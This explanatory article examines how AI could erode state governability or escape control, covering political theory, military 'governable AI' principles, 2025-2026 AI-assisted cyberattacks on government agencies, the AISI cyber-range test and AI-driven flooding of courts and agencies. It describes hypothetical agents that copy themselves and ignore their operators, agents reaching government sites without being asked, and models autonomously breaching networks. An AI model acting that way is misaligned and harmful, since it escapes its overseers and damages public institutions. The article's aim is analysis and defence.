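# Loss of governability: how AI could be used to undermine state control or get out of control

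## What governability means for a state and for an AI system

Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for a society or a technical system can steer and correct it. Political scientists have applied the term to countries since the 1970s, when several rich democracies seemed to be getting harder for their governments to control. The US military and NATO began applying it to artificial intelligence around 2020. They call an AI system governable, roughly, if it can be shut off when it misbehaves.

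AI can reduce governability in both senses. People can use it to weaken, evade or seize a state, and AI systems can themselves end up beyond anyone's control. Concern has grown with AI agents, which use software and other tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Writing on AI has no settled definition of "loss of governability", but older political and military uses of "governability" provide most of what a definition needs.

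### The political meaning

The word "governability" became popular when the long post-war boom ended in oil shocks, double-digit inflation, rising unemployment and waves of strikes. *The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975), a central text of the period, asked whether the industrial democracies could keep functioning with their inherited political institutions. It was a report to the Trilateral Commission, which private citizens of Western Europe, Japan and North America had formed in 1973 to encourage cooperation among the three regions. Each author covered one region, and Samuel Huntington's chapter on the United States became the most influential.

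The German sociologist Claus Offe, in *Ungovernability*, sets out Huntington's argument. In the 1960s many groups that had taken little part in politics became active and asked the government for more, above all education and social security. Spending rose until it strained public finances. The same egalitarian mood weakened respect for authority based on expertise, hierarchy or wealth. Governments therefore took on more work while losing the authority to ask citizens for sacrifices. Offe calls this "demand overload". Huntington's remedy was to accept "potentially desirable limits to the indefinite extension of political democracy".

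The warnings of the 1970s about ungovernability now look exaggerated. Crozier and colleagues cited a report that Willy Brandt, before he resigned as West German chancellor in 1974, gave Western Europe only 20 or 30 more years of democracy. Half a century later, most of the region still holds free elections. The diagnosis may still have had some basis, since governments changed course after 1979, and Offe treats the rise of Thatcherism as a response to it. But anyone who now predicts that a technology will make societies ungovernable is making a kind of forecast that has a poor record.

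Offe keeps the structure of Huntington's argument but not its politics. He considers a country ungovernable when its institutions create problems and conflicts that they cannot process in an orderly way. Ungovernability is thus a property of the institutions, which a crisis only reveals. In the pure case, the disruptive forces come from inside the system and are too strong to subside on their own, and only a major rebuilding of institutions restores order.

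He cautions that the line between a tolerable and an insufficient capacity to govern is partly a value judgement, although he thinks most people would agree that a state falls short if it chronically fails to make and enforce laws, provide basic services or resolve major conflicts. He also cautions that the diagnosis does not determine the remedy. A conservative who sees an overloaded government wants it to promise less, while a social democrat wants to give it more resources. Politicians can also use the word simply to attack opponents in a campaign. In 1975 Heinz Kühn, the Social Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, warned that West Germany would become "ungovernable" if his Christian Democratic opponents won the federal elections.

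AI partly fits Offe's pattern. Governments fund the technology, permit its sale and buy it for their own offices, so they will have helped cause some of the trouble it brings them. Offe raises the similar possibility that regulators permitted the behaviour that later overwhelmed them in the 2008 financial crisis. But the older idea of an external shock seems to fit better when a small country is harmed by a model built and released abroad.

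### Three places where AI can act

Offe looks mainly at institutions. The Dutch political scientist Jan Kooiman defined governability more broadly, dividing it into three components: the governing system, the system to be governed, and the interactions between them. A country can become less governable even while its ministries work as well as before, if its society grows more complex, more divided or better at resisting.

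AI can affect all three components of governability. In the governing system, an intruder can use it to break into a ministry's computers, a faction can use it to take over the ministry, and officials can hand their work to it. In the system to be governed, an armed group with autonomous weapons becomes harder to police. The state would also have to govern AI agents that nobody controls, which have no address and no legal person for a court to summon. The interactions are the tax returns, permit applications, inspections, complaints and elections through which a state and its people deal with each other. AI can multiply or falsify these interactions. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also expect AI to make some activity harder for the state to observe and record.

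State capacity, a more common term in political science, means a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to tax, enforce law and provide services. It describes the governing system, so it is one part of governability. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, a ruling elite's ability to impose its will on society without negotiating, from infrastructural power. The latter is the capacity to put policy into effect throughout the territory, and it relies heavily on society's cooperation. Mann observed that a modern state can tax income at source, retrieve a mass of information about everyone and enforce its will within a day almost anywhere in its territory.

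That reach depends on specialised central services, a literate population, a common currency and common measures, and good transport and communications. Much of this now runs on software, so AI could strengthen or weaken it. The states with the most infrastructural power therefore have the most to lose, because they rely on systems that a medieval king never had, such as a national tax register.

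### The engineering meaning

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted a set of ethical principles for AI, the fifth of which is "governable". The department committed to designing AI that fulfils its intended function, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO included "governability" among the six principles of its first AI strategy in 2021. Its wording is similar, but it also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction".

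Neither text specifies who or what must do the detecting and the switching off. But the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, a 2019 proposal from the department's outside advisers, called for "human or automated disengagement". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* explains that the board accepted that people cannot supervise every action of a fast system, so it wanted systems that could shut down automatically when they went off course. The department left the phrase out of its final wording. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, reduced the principle to a requirement that there be a way to turn the system off. An automatic cut-out meets that requirement, but it moves part of the control from a person to another piece of software,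 which may itself fail.

The American principles appear to remain in force in late 2026, though with much weaker policy support. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). It also orders officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. Yet in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described the department's "Responsible AI" programme as the means of implementing the 2020 principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also records that, under the January strategy, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The companies that supply the models typically set these policies.

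The Pentagon's practice is weaker than its written principles. The department reported 378 uses of AI to the auditors as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts that month. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials concede that AI projects do not always keep closely to the department's guidelines. These findings show that a written principle is poor evidence that a weapon has a working off switch, though they do not show that any particular weapon lacks one.

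NATO's version has firmer support. The alliance's revised strategy restates all six principles, and NATO (2024) made implementing them a priority when it released the strategy in July 2024. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence and security start-ups, still lists governability among the principles it uses to assess companies (*NIF Responsible Investment Strategy*, 2026).

Both texts assume that the operator possesses the machine. That is reasonable for target-recognition software on an army's own servers, but not for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The texts also consider only one system at a time. An agency might be able to switch off each of its systems separately but be unable to operate with all of them off.

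### What counts as a loss

Governing a state consists mostly of five functions: seeing what is happening, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision, raising the revenue to pay for it, and having people obey without being forced. The list omits services such as schools and hospitals because a state that can do these five things can provide them. Each function has a rough counterpart for an AI system, so a definition of governability that covers both can start from this list.

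| Function | A state has lost it when | An operator has lost it when |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | officials no longer know who lives, trades or carries arms in the territory | nobody can tell what the AI system is doing |
| Deciding | the government cannot reach decisions, or others make them in its place | nobody responsible can set or change the system's task |
| Enforcing | police and courts cannot compel people who refuse | nobody can halt the system, even by cutting its power |
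| Raising revenue | tax receipts no longer cover the cost of governing | the system runs on money or computers outside the operator's reach |
| Being obeyed | officials, soldiers and citizens stop treating orders as binding | the system does not follow the instructions it receives |

Enforcement includes what Max Weber called the monopoly on force, the state's successful claim to be the only lawful user of violence in its territory. Enforcement is separate from obedience because no state has enough police to compel everyone. Most people pay their taxes and stop at red lights without an officer beside them. If they lose this habit of compliance, enforcement soon fails too.

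When a state loses control of a function, the extent of the loss matters as much as which function it is. Offe gives three kinds of example. A state can fail in space, when warlords, cartels or guerrillas hold part of the country. It can fail in time, when it foresees a problem such as climate change but cannot act early enough. Or it can lose control of a single policy area, as governments have with parts of finance and the internet, while everything else works normally. AI could produce any of these failures. For example, a government might control all of its territory but lose control of the payment system.

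A society has lost governability when three conditions hold. Its state can no longer perform one or more of the five functions over a substantial part of its territory, population or policy. The failure lasts long enough for other actors to fill the gap or for people to organise their lives around it. And the state cannot restore the function with the laws, staff and money it has. Similarly, an AI system has become ungovernable when nobody can direct, correct or stop it, and regaining that ability would be extremely costly or impossible. Deciding what counts as "substantial" or "long enough" takes judgement, as Offe warned, so some cases will be borderline. Both kinds of loss come in degrees, and some are permanent while others end after years of rebuilding.

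Hurricane Katrina shows a gap in the definition. The storm struck New Orleans in August 2005, killed about 1,800 people, left a million homeless and did $81 billion of damage. For several days the authorities could not see, reach or protect many of the people in the city. Offe calls this a case of "temporary ungovernability" and asks how much of the blame belongs to neglected levees and poor evacuation plans rather than the weather.

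Katrina was a terrible failure of government, but it does not qualify as a loss of governability under the stricter test. Two functions, seeing and enforcing, broke down in one region. The federal government continued to tax and make decisions, and its soldiers obeyed when it sent them in. Order returned to the city within about a week, and no rival authority took over. For the same reason, an AI-assisted attack that blacked out a region for a week would not qualify, however much harm it did. By contrast, Offe lists Colombia among the countries unable to enforce their own territorial integrity, and guerrillas ruled whole rural districts there for decades, collecting taxes and settling disputes.

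### Why more control is not always better

A state could perform all five functions well and still be a tyranny. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe this problem in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. They call a state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", and a strong state that society cannot restrain a "despotic" one. They argue that liberty survives in the corridor between the two, where state and society are both strong and roughly in balance.

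The corridor is narrow because rulers and social groups keep trying to gain an advantage over each other. The right balance differs between countries, so one society cannot simply copy another's institutions. When the state grows stronger, courts, unions, newspapers and voters have to grow stronger with it. New technology upsets the balance from outside, and Bullock and colleagues argue that very capable AI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. Citizens and private groups might gain abilities that overwhelm the authorities, or the authorities might gain the means to watch everyone. For example, AI could analyse every street camera continuously, where police once looked at the footage after a crime.

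In one small example from 2022, US regulators had Tesla recall a self-driving update that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law forbids this, but police rarely enforce it, and the rule arguably depends on that leniency. When software makes every infraction visible, a tolerable rule can become harsh. The case involves only one car maker, so it is weak evidence about AI and liberty in general, and the wider argument remains theoretical. But it does show that a proposal to protect governability by giving the state more surveillance and more force has its own drawback.

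The corridor also helps with coups, which the list of functions handles poorly. After a successful coup, the ministries may gather information, make decisions, tax and enforce exactly as before. The coup changes who commands them and whether anyone can correct those people. Governability therefore has to mean steering by people who hold power under the state's own rules and remain answerable under them, which a usurper with an efficient police force does not provide.

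### Two routes and a slower process

AI could cause a loss of governability in two main ways. Subversion is the deliberate use of AI by people to weaken, evade or seize the state. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible, although researchers disagree about where the technical boundary lies. The difference is whether a person still directs the AI. For example, it is subversion when a criminal gang releases an agent to steal money and can call it back. The incident becomes a loss of control if the agent copies itself to other computers and stops responding to the gang.

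The difference between people using AI to subvert a state and AI getting out of control matters for prevention. Police can arrest a gang, and a government can deter or bargain with a hostile state, but if an AI agent acts under no one's control, there is nobody to arrest or bargain with. Making AI systems easier to control, on the other hand, gives little protection against subversion, since a rebel's drone may respond perfectly to an off switch that the rebel holds. Making AI more obedient to whoever runs it could even help subverters, who also need reliable tools. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is mainly a problem of AI getting out of control.

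Gradual delegation fits neither description at first. Governments hand tasks to AI one by one because it does them faster or more cheaply, and nobody means to give up control. Offe describes something similar in the privatisations that began in the 1980s, when governments sold off water, energy and transport networks for efficiency and so gave away some of their own capacity to decide. Even if every AI system followed its instructions and had a working off switch, officials could be afraid to use the switch because the people who knew how to do the work had left.

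## AI-assisted attacks on government computer systems

The best-documented use of AI against governments is breaking into their computers. Until 2025, AI mostly helped hackers with individual tasks, such as writing convincing emails. In September of that year, the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to attack around 30 organisations at once, with AI agents doing 80 to 90% of the work. By autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were attacking public bodies with ready-made tools of this kind. These attacks count as subversion because people chose to launch them and could call them off. In 2026, AI agents also reached some government sites without being told to, which is a problem of control.

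### What AI changes for an attacker

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the networks of US civilian agencies, calls the new tools "agentic offensive frameworks". They connect a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to hacking software. An operator describes a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help, as Greig explains in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

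Developers originally built such software for security staff, who attack their own organisation's network to find its weak points. Artex, the framework that officials mention most, is open source, so anyone can copy it. Pavithran reports in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and that the FBI thinks the true number is higher.

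Speed is the easiest change to measure. Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. An office that reviews its security alerts every morning might not learn of such a break-in until it had succeeded. One group can also attack far more targets. Microsoft found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations around the world.

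Attackers also need less skill. The FBI warned that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes falling costs to the wide availability of the frameworks, which run on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target town councils and county courts that were once too small to bother with.

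The methods have changed much less. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA states that the frameworks change neither the tactics attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC likewise found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting. But defenders can no longer count on nobody looking for those weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

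There are already signs that this could change. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaching universities in Asia had apparently used another framework, Cairn, to discover a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

### The record of autumn 2026

CISA published its alert on 30 November. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving the frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

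On 5 December the FBI added that such campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. The bureau named no victims and announced no arrests, but it published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

Both agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, attributes the change to an executive order from the Trump administration. Anyone who searches federal documents from late 2026 for "AI" alone is likely to miss relevant ones.

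Many US bodies disclosed breaches in the weeks before the alert. They included the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts. For most of these breaches, nobody has publicly established what tools the intruders used, so they cannot all be counted as AI attacks. Widespread outages also disrupted federal systems that autumn, including some at the National Security Agency, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

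The most serious allegation is that hackers tied to China used Artex to enter systems at several US agencies. The *New York Times* reported the suspicion on 4 December, citing US officials. The systems included an unclassified one that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse publicly available information, and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database in which police look up wanted people and stolen property. Others belonged to the Agriculture Department.

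The evidence is uneven across the three. Officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the CIA-used system but described the use of Artex on the FBI database only as likely, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which relays the newspaper's account. The FBI's 13 November alert on Artex did not mention the agency breaches or attribute them to China, and Microsoft's findings about a China-aligned group do not establish that the same people were responsible. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, rejected the allegations as "politically motivated disinformation". The public case therefore rests on unnamed officials, which is common in espionage cases but leaves outsiders with little to check.

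Other countries saw a similar increase. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Artex was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. Dozens of countries have reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks, according to Greig, and Ghana and Canada reported incidents on 30 November.

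These reports give little idea of how many attacks there were, and publicity about AI attacks may have prompted more organisations to look for intruders. But firms that help victims recover told Reuters that the number of breaches over the previous month was 30% to 100% higher than a year earlier. Reports from several countries and from private firms all indicate an increase, so the rise is very probably real, though it is uncertain how much of it is due to AI.

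### A test on a hardened network

The autumn attackers mostly used cheap models against neglected systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied what the strongest models could do against a well-built system. It spent five months creating Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

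Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy was not deliberately built with a weak path for a model to find, and it followed many recommended defensive practices. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. Its only goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's computers without human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not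 seen in its earlier networks.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models were reliably beating a much harder network, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

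Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026) lists them in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
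- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or decades-old software. It is less clear whether this made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Old systems are a common way into government networks, so their absence may have made the test harder. AISI also thinks that a bigger budget, or a person steering the agent, could produce better results.

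*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The comparison did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

The missing safeguards may matter least of all the conditions in the long run. A company can restrict its own service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. In 2025 open-weight models lagged the best closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months, and AISI found in 2026 that the gap had narrowed. AISI cautioned that the narrowing does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, criminals could have something like GPT-6 Astra's abilities, without its safeguards, during 2027.

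### Which governing functions stopped

A break-in can harm a state without making it less able to govern. The effect on governing depends on which of the five functions stopped (seeing, deciding, enforcing, raising revenue or being obeyed) and for how long. Public records contain only part of this information.

| Case | What happened | Function involved | Known interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA-used analysis system, 2026 | Suspected China-linked hackers entered an unclassified system | Seeing | None known; a US official said the problem was resolved |
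| FBI crime database, 2026 | Suspected China-linked hackers compromised it | Seeing and enforcing | No outage reported |
| Agriculture Department, 2026 | Staff took several systems offline after a breach | Mainly services | Length not public |
| Federal bankruptcy courts, 2026 | A cyberattack caused an outage; AI's role is not established | Enforcing, in civil matters | Length not public |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Criminals disabled tax and customs systems without AI agents | Raising revenue | About two months |

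The two cases involving intelligence and police systems appear to be thefts of information, and it is still unclear whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive. The Associated Press quoted an official as saying that the system used by the CIA held no classified material. States have survived much larger thefts. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personnel and background-check records of about 22 million people. This was a severe loss for American intelligence, but the government continued to collect taxes, make payments and enforce the law as before.

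Data theft could still damage governability indirectly. Someone with access to a police database can warn the people in it, and can do more harm if they can also change the records, because officers who no longer trust the records may stop acting on them. There is no public evidence that this happened to the FBI's database.

Attacks that disable systems are closer to a loss of governability. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, some of the autumn attacks caused downtime while others gave the intruders a foothold for later activity. Neither the NCSC nor CISA's alert gave the length of any outages. On the published evidence, no AI-assisted attack has yet stopped a national government from collecting taxes, paying its staff or policing for any length of time.

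Attacks on government computer systems can disrupt many public services at once, as happened in Costa Rica in 2022. In April, Conti, a criminal gang that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, broke into the finance ministry, and the platforms for filing taxes and clearing customs went down. The attacks spread to more than 20 other public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. Customs officers went back to paper, goods piled up at the borders, and thousands of teachers received the wrong pay or none. At the end of May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, whose hospitals and clinics lost access to digital patient records. The government refused to pay Conti. It restored the tax platform in mid-June and the customs platform later that month.

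Costa Rica's failure to raise revenue lasted about two months, but it falls short of a loss of governability. Businesses could still pay some taxes by hand, no rival authority collected them instead, and the police and courts kept working. Conti announced that it meant to overthrow the government, but nobody rose up. The case comes closest to the definition on the third condition, whether the state can restore the function with its own laws, staff and money. Costa Rica needed emergency powers and help from Spain, the United States and private companies such as Microsoft.

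The gangs did all this without AI agents, so AI is not necessary for an attack on this scale. AI would mainly let attackers do the same to many governments at once. Foreign helpers could come to Costa Rica because few other states were in the same trouble. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that overwhelmed recovery firms were already turning victims away. A wave of simultaneous attacks could leave small countries waiting months for specialists, and an outage that would have lasted weeks might then last long enough for people to organise their lives around it. No country has yet experienced this, but it is a reasonable inference from the shortage.

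### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin reports that Chismon expects this because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has usually lost little and moves on, but a defender's agent that wrongly isolates the server that pays pensions causes the outage it was supposed to prevent.

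The NCSC itself, however, has found that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. CISA advises organisations to install updates promptly, keep fewer systems on the open internet, require stronger logins and divide networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. The present frameworks are also noisy, and so fairly easy to detect. If this is right, the attackers' advantage comes mostly from defenders' neglect, and a government could remove much of that advantage by paying for known remedies.

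There are three reasons to be careful with that conclusion. A government may have thousands of systems, and one neglected server can let an intruder in. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC itself blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Its finding also covers only the attacks it has seen, and noisy attacks are the easiest to see. The agency accepts that future frameworks may be built for stealth.

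The third reason is Zero Energy, which followed many of the recommended practices and was still compromised in every completed run. It is an imperfect counterexample, because the setup error departed from good practice, as did having nobody respond to intruders. But it suggests that the basics will protect less as attackers get stronger models. When AISI released its results, the NCSC concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the best models had changed the risk for every organisation.

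Governments are trying to use the same technology for defence. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, is leading work on how to apply the most capable models safely across government, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Defenders have some advantages because they own the network. They can let an AI search all of it for flaws and fix what it finds before an attacker arrives. Whether they gain as much as attackers depends largely on how quickly they can make repairs, and quick repairs take staff and money. The US is not well placed to make them. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained after the December reports that job cuts had weakened CISA and that it had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

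The FBI advises defenders to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems immediately, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Three hours is too short for a committee to meet, so some automation seems unavoidable. But it also creates a risk to governability, because an attacker who learns what triggers the software might be able to make it disconnect a tax office. An agency that adopts the FBI's advice therefore also needs a quick way for a person to reverse the shutdown, and a way to keep essential payments going while the systems are offline.

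## Overloading agencies and hiding activity from them

An agency falls behind if people send it more cases than its staff can handle, and it cannot tax or inspect activity that it does not know about. Both problems can arise without anyone breaking into its computers. AI makes it easier to send cases and hide activity, but it also helps governments process cases and watch people. Its effect on governability therefore depends on whether governments gain more from it than the people who overload or evade them. Most people who overload an agency just want a benefit, a document or a hearing, so their requests are not subversion.

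### Legibility and the absent state

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments need the societies they rule to be easy to record, a quality he called legibility. Early modern states pressed people to take permanent surnames, use standard measures and register their land, because a tax collector who could not tell one villager or field from another had to rely on what local people told him. Birth registers and company accounts now serve the same purpose.

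Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help people avoid such records in three ways. It can create synthetic identities, so that one person might apply for the same benefit many times under different names. It can devise complex financial structures, such as chains of partnerships that take an auditor weeks to trace. And if billions of AI agents trade, submit applications and correspond for their users, officials may be able to examine only a small part of this activity, even if nobody hides it.

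The state can use AI too, so Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" between those who want society to be more transparent and those who use AI to stay hidden. They also suggest that AI could let governments manage rules too complex for human officials. So in their view, the state drifts towards the "absent Leviathan" of the narrow corridor framework only if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than inside government.

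One of the three, Samuel Hammond, had already described this outcome in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a scenario in which the US government barely adapts. Between 2032 and 2035, regulators lose track of a booming economy, and some suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks", named after attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. AI accountants make tax returns so convoluted that the authorities can audit only a much smaller share of them. Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators that use AI judges. Private platforms gradually take over checking food, workplaces and products.

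Hammond cites ride-hailing as a precedent. Apps such as Uber cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90% to 10% in five years, and much of the power to set standards passed from a public commission to companies. But New York later licensed the apps' drivers and, in 2018, capped the number of their cars. This shows that a government can fall behind a technology and then recover some control. Hammond's scenario is a forecast, and much of it follows from the assumption that government does not adapt.

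### How a modest increase swamps an office

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why an office can seem to cope well until shortly before it fails. Suppose an agency can close μ cases a day and λ new ones arrive. In the simplest model, the mean time from a case's arrival to its closure is 1/(μ − λ) days. With μ = 100, the results are:

| New cases a day (λ) | Mean time to clear a case | Average number of open cases |
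|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a day without limit |

Going from 80 to 99 cases a day adds about 24% to the work but makes the wait 20 times longer, because an office near its limit rarely has the spare capacity to catch up after a busy morning.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Handling times also vary at random, with many short cases and a few long ones. The agency handles one case at a time, in order of arrival. Nobody gives up waiting, and staff don't speed up or turn cases away. The formula holds only when λ is below μ and the queue has had time to settle.

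Most of these assumptions don't hold for real agencies. Agencies hire people, reject duplicates in batches and put urgent cases first, so backlogs don't grow forever. But delays get worse when campaigns send their letters in bursts and when people who have waited too long write again to ask why. The table therefore shows the general pattern and does not predict the wait at any particular office.

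Longer requests do similar damage by lowering μ. If each case takes 20% more time, the agency can close only about 83 a day. At λ = 80, the mean time rises from 0.05 to 0.3 days, even though the number of incoming cases is unchanged.

Until recently, the effort of submitting a case kept λ down. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes some procedures as "rationed through friction", meaning that fewer people use them because they take time or expertise. Its examples are planning objections, letters to elected representatives, information requests and consultation responses. Even small conveniences raise demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports went up by 33%. The same increase would take the office in the table from 80 cases a day to 106, which is more than it can close.

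### The fake comments of 2017

Government agencies were receiving mass-produced submissions before chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, most of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed the repeal used automated software to send 7.7 million under invented names.

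The commission still reached a decision, repealing the rule that December, but the flood of fakes made the comments nearly useless as a guide to public opinion. Researchers spotted many of the fakes because the same stock phrases kept appearing in different arrangements. A language model can word every comment differently, so that test would now catch far fewer.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey of AI-driven demand. It covers 2,288 services in 12 countries and identifies 84 cases in which officials or another reputable source attributed a surge to AI. In 87% of the cases, people had simply used a chatbot to write text. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, so requests that take longer to handle seem to be a more common problem than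 additional requests.

Schmitz and colleagues judged the strain to be moderate so far. They looked only for positive cases, so their figures cannot show how common flooding is or prove that AI caused it. Only 25 of the cases have counts over several years, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

**Courts.** *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Their share rose in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts, but not in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

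These cases also generate more work. By the second quarter of 2025, they produced 158% more motions, orders and other entries in their first 180 days than the average before capable chatbots, and they were not ending any sooner. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection is weaker here because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before the technology existed. The second implies that 18% is too low. Neither affects the count of cases, which is firmer evidence. But everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved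 that AI caused the rise.

The evidence is less certain for state courts, which hear most American cases. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The team therefore calibrated its estimate against filings that cite AI-invented cases.

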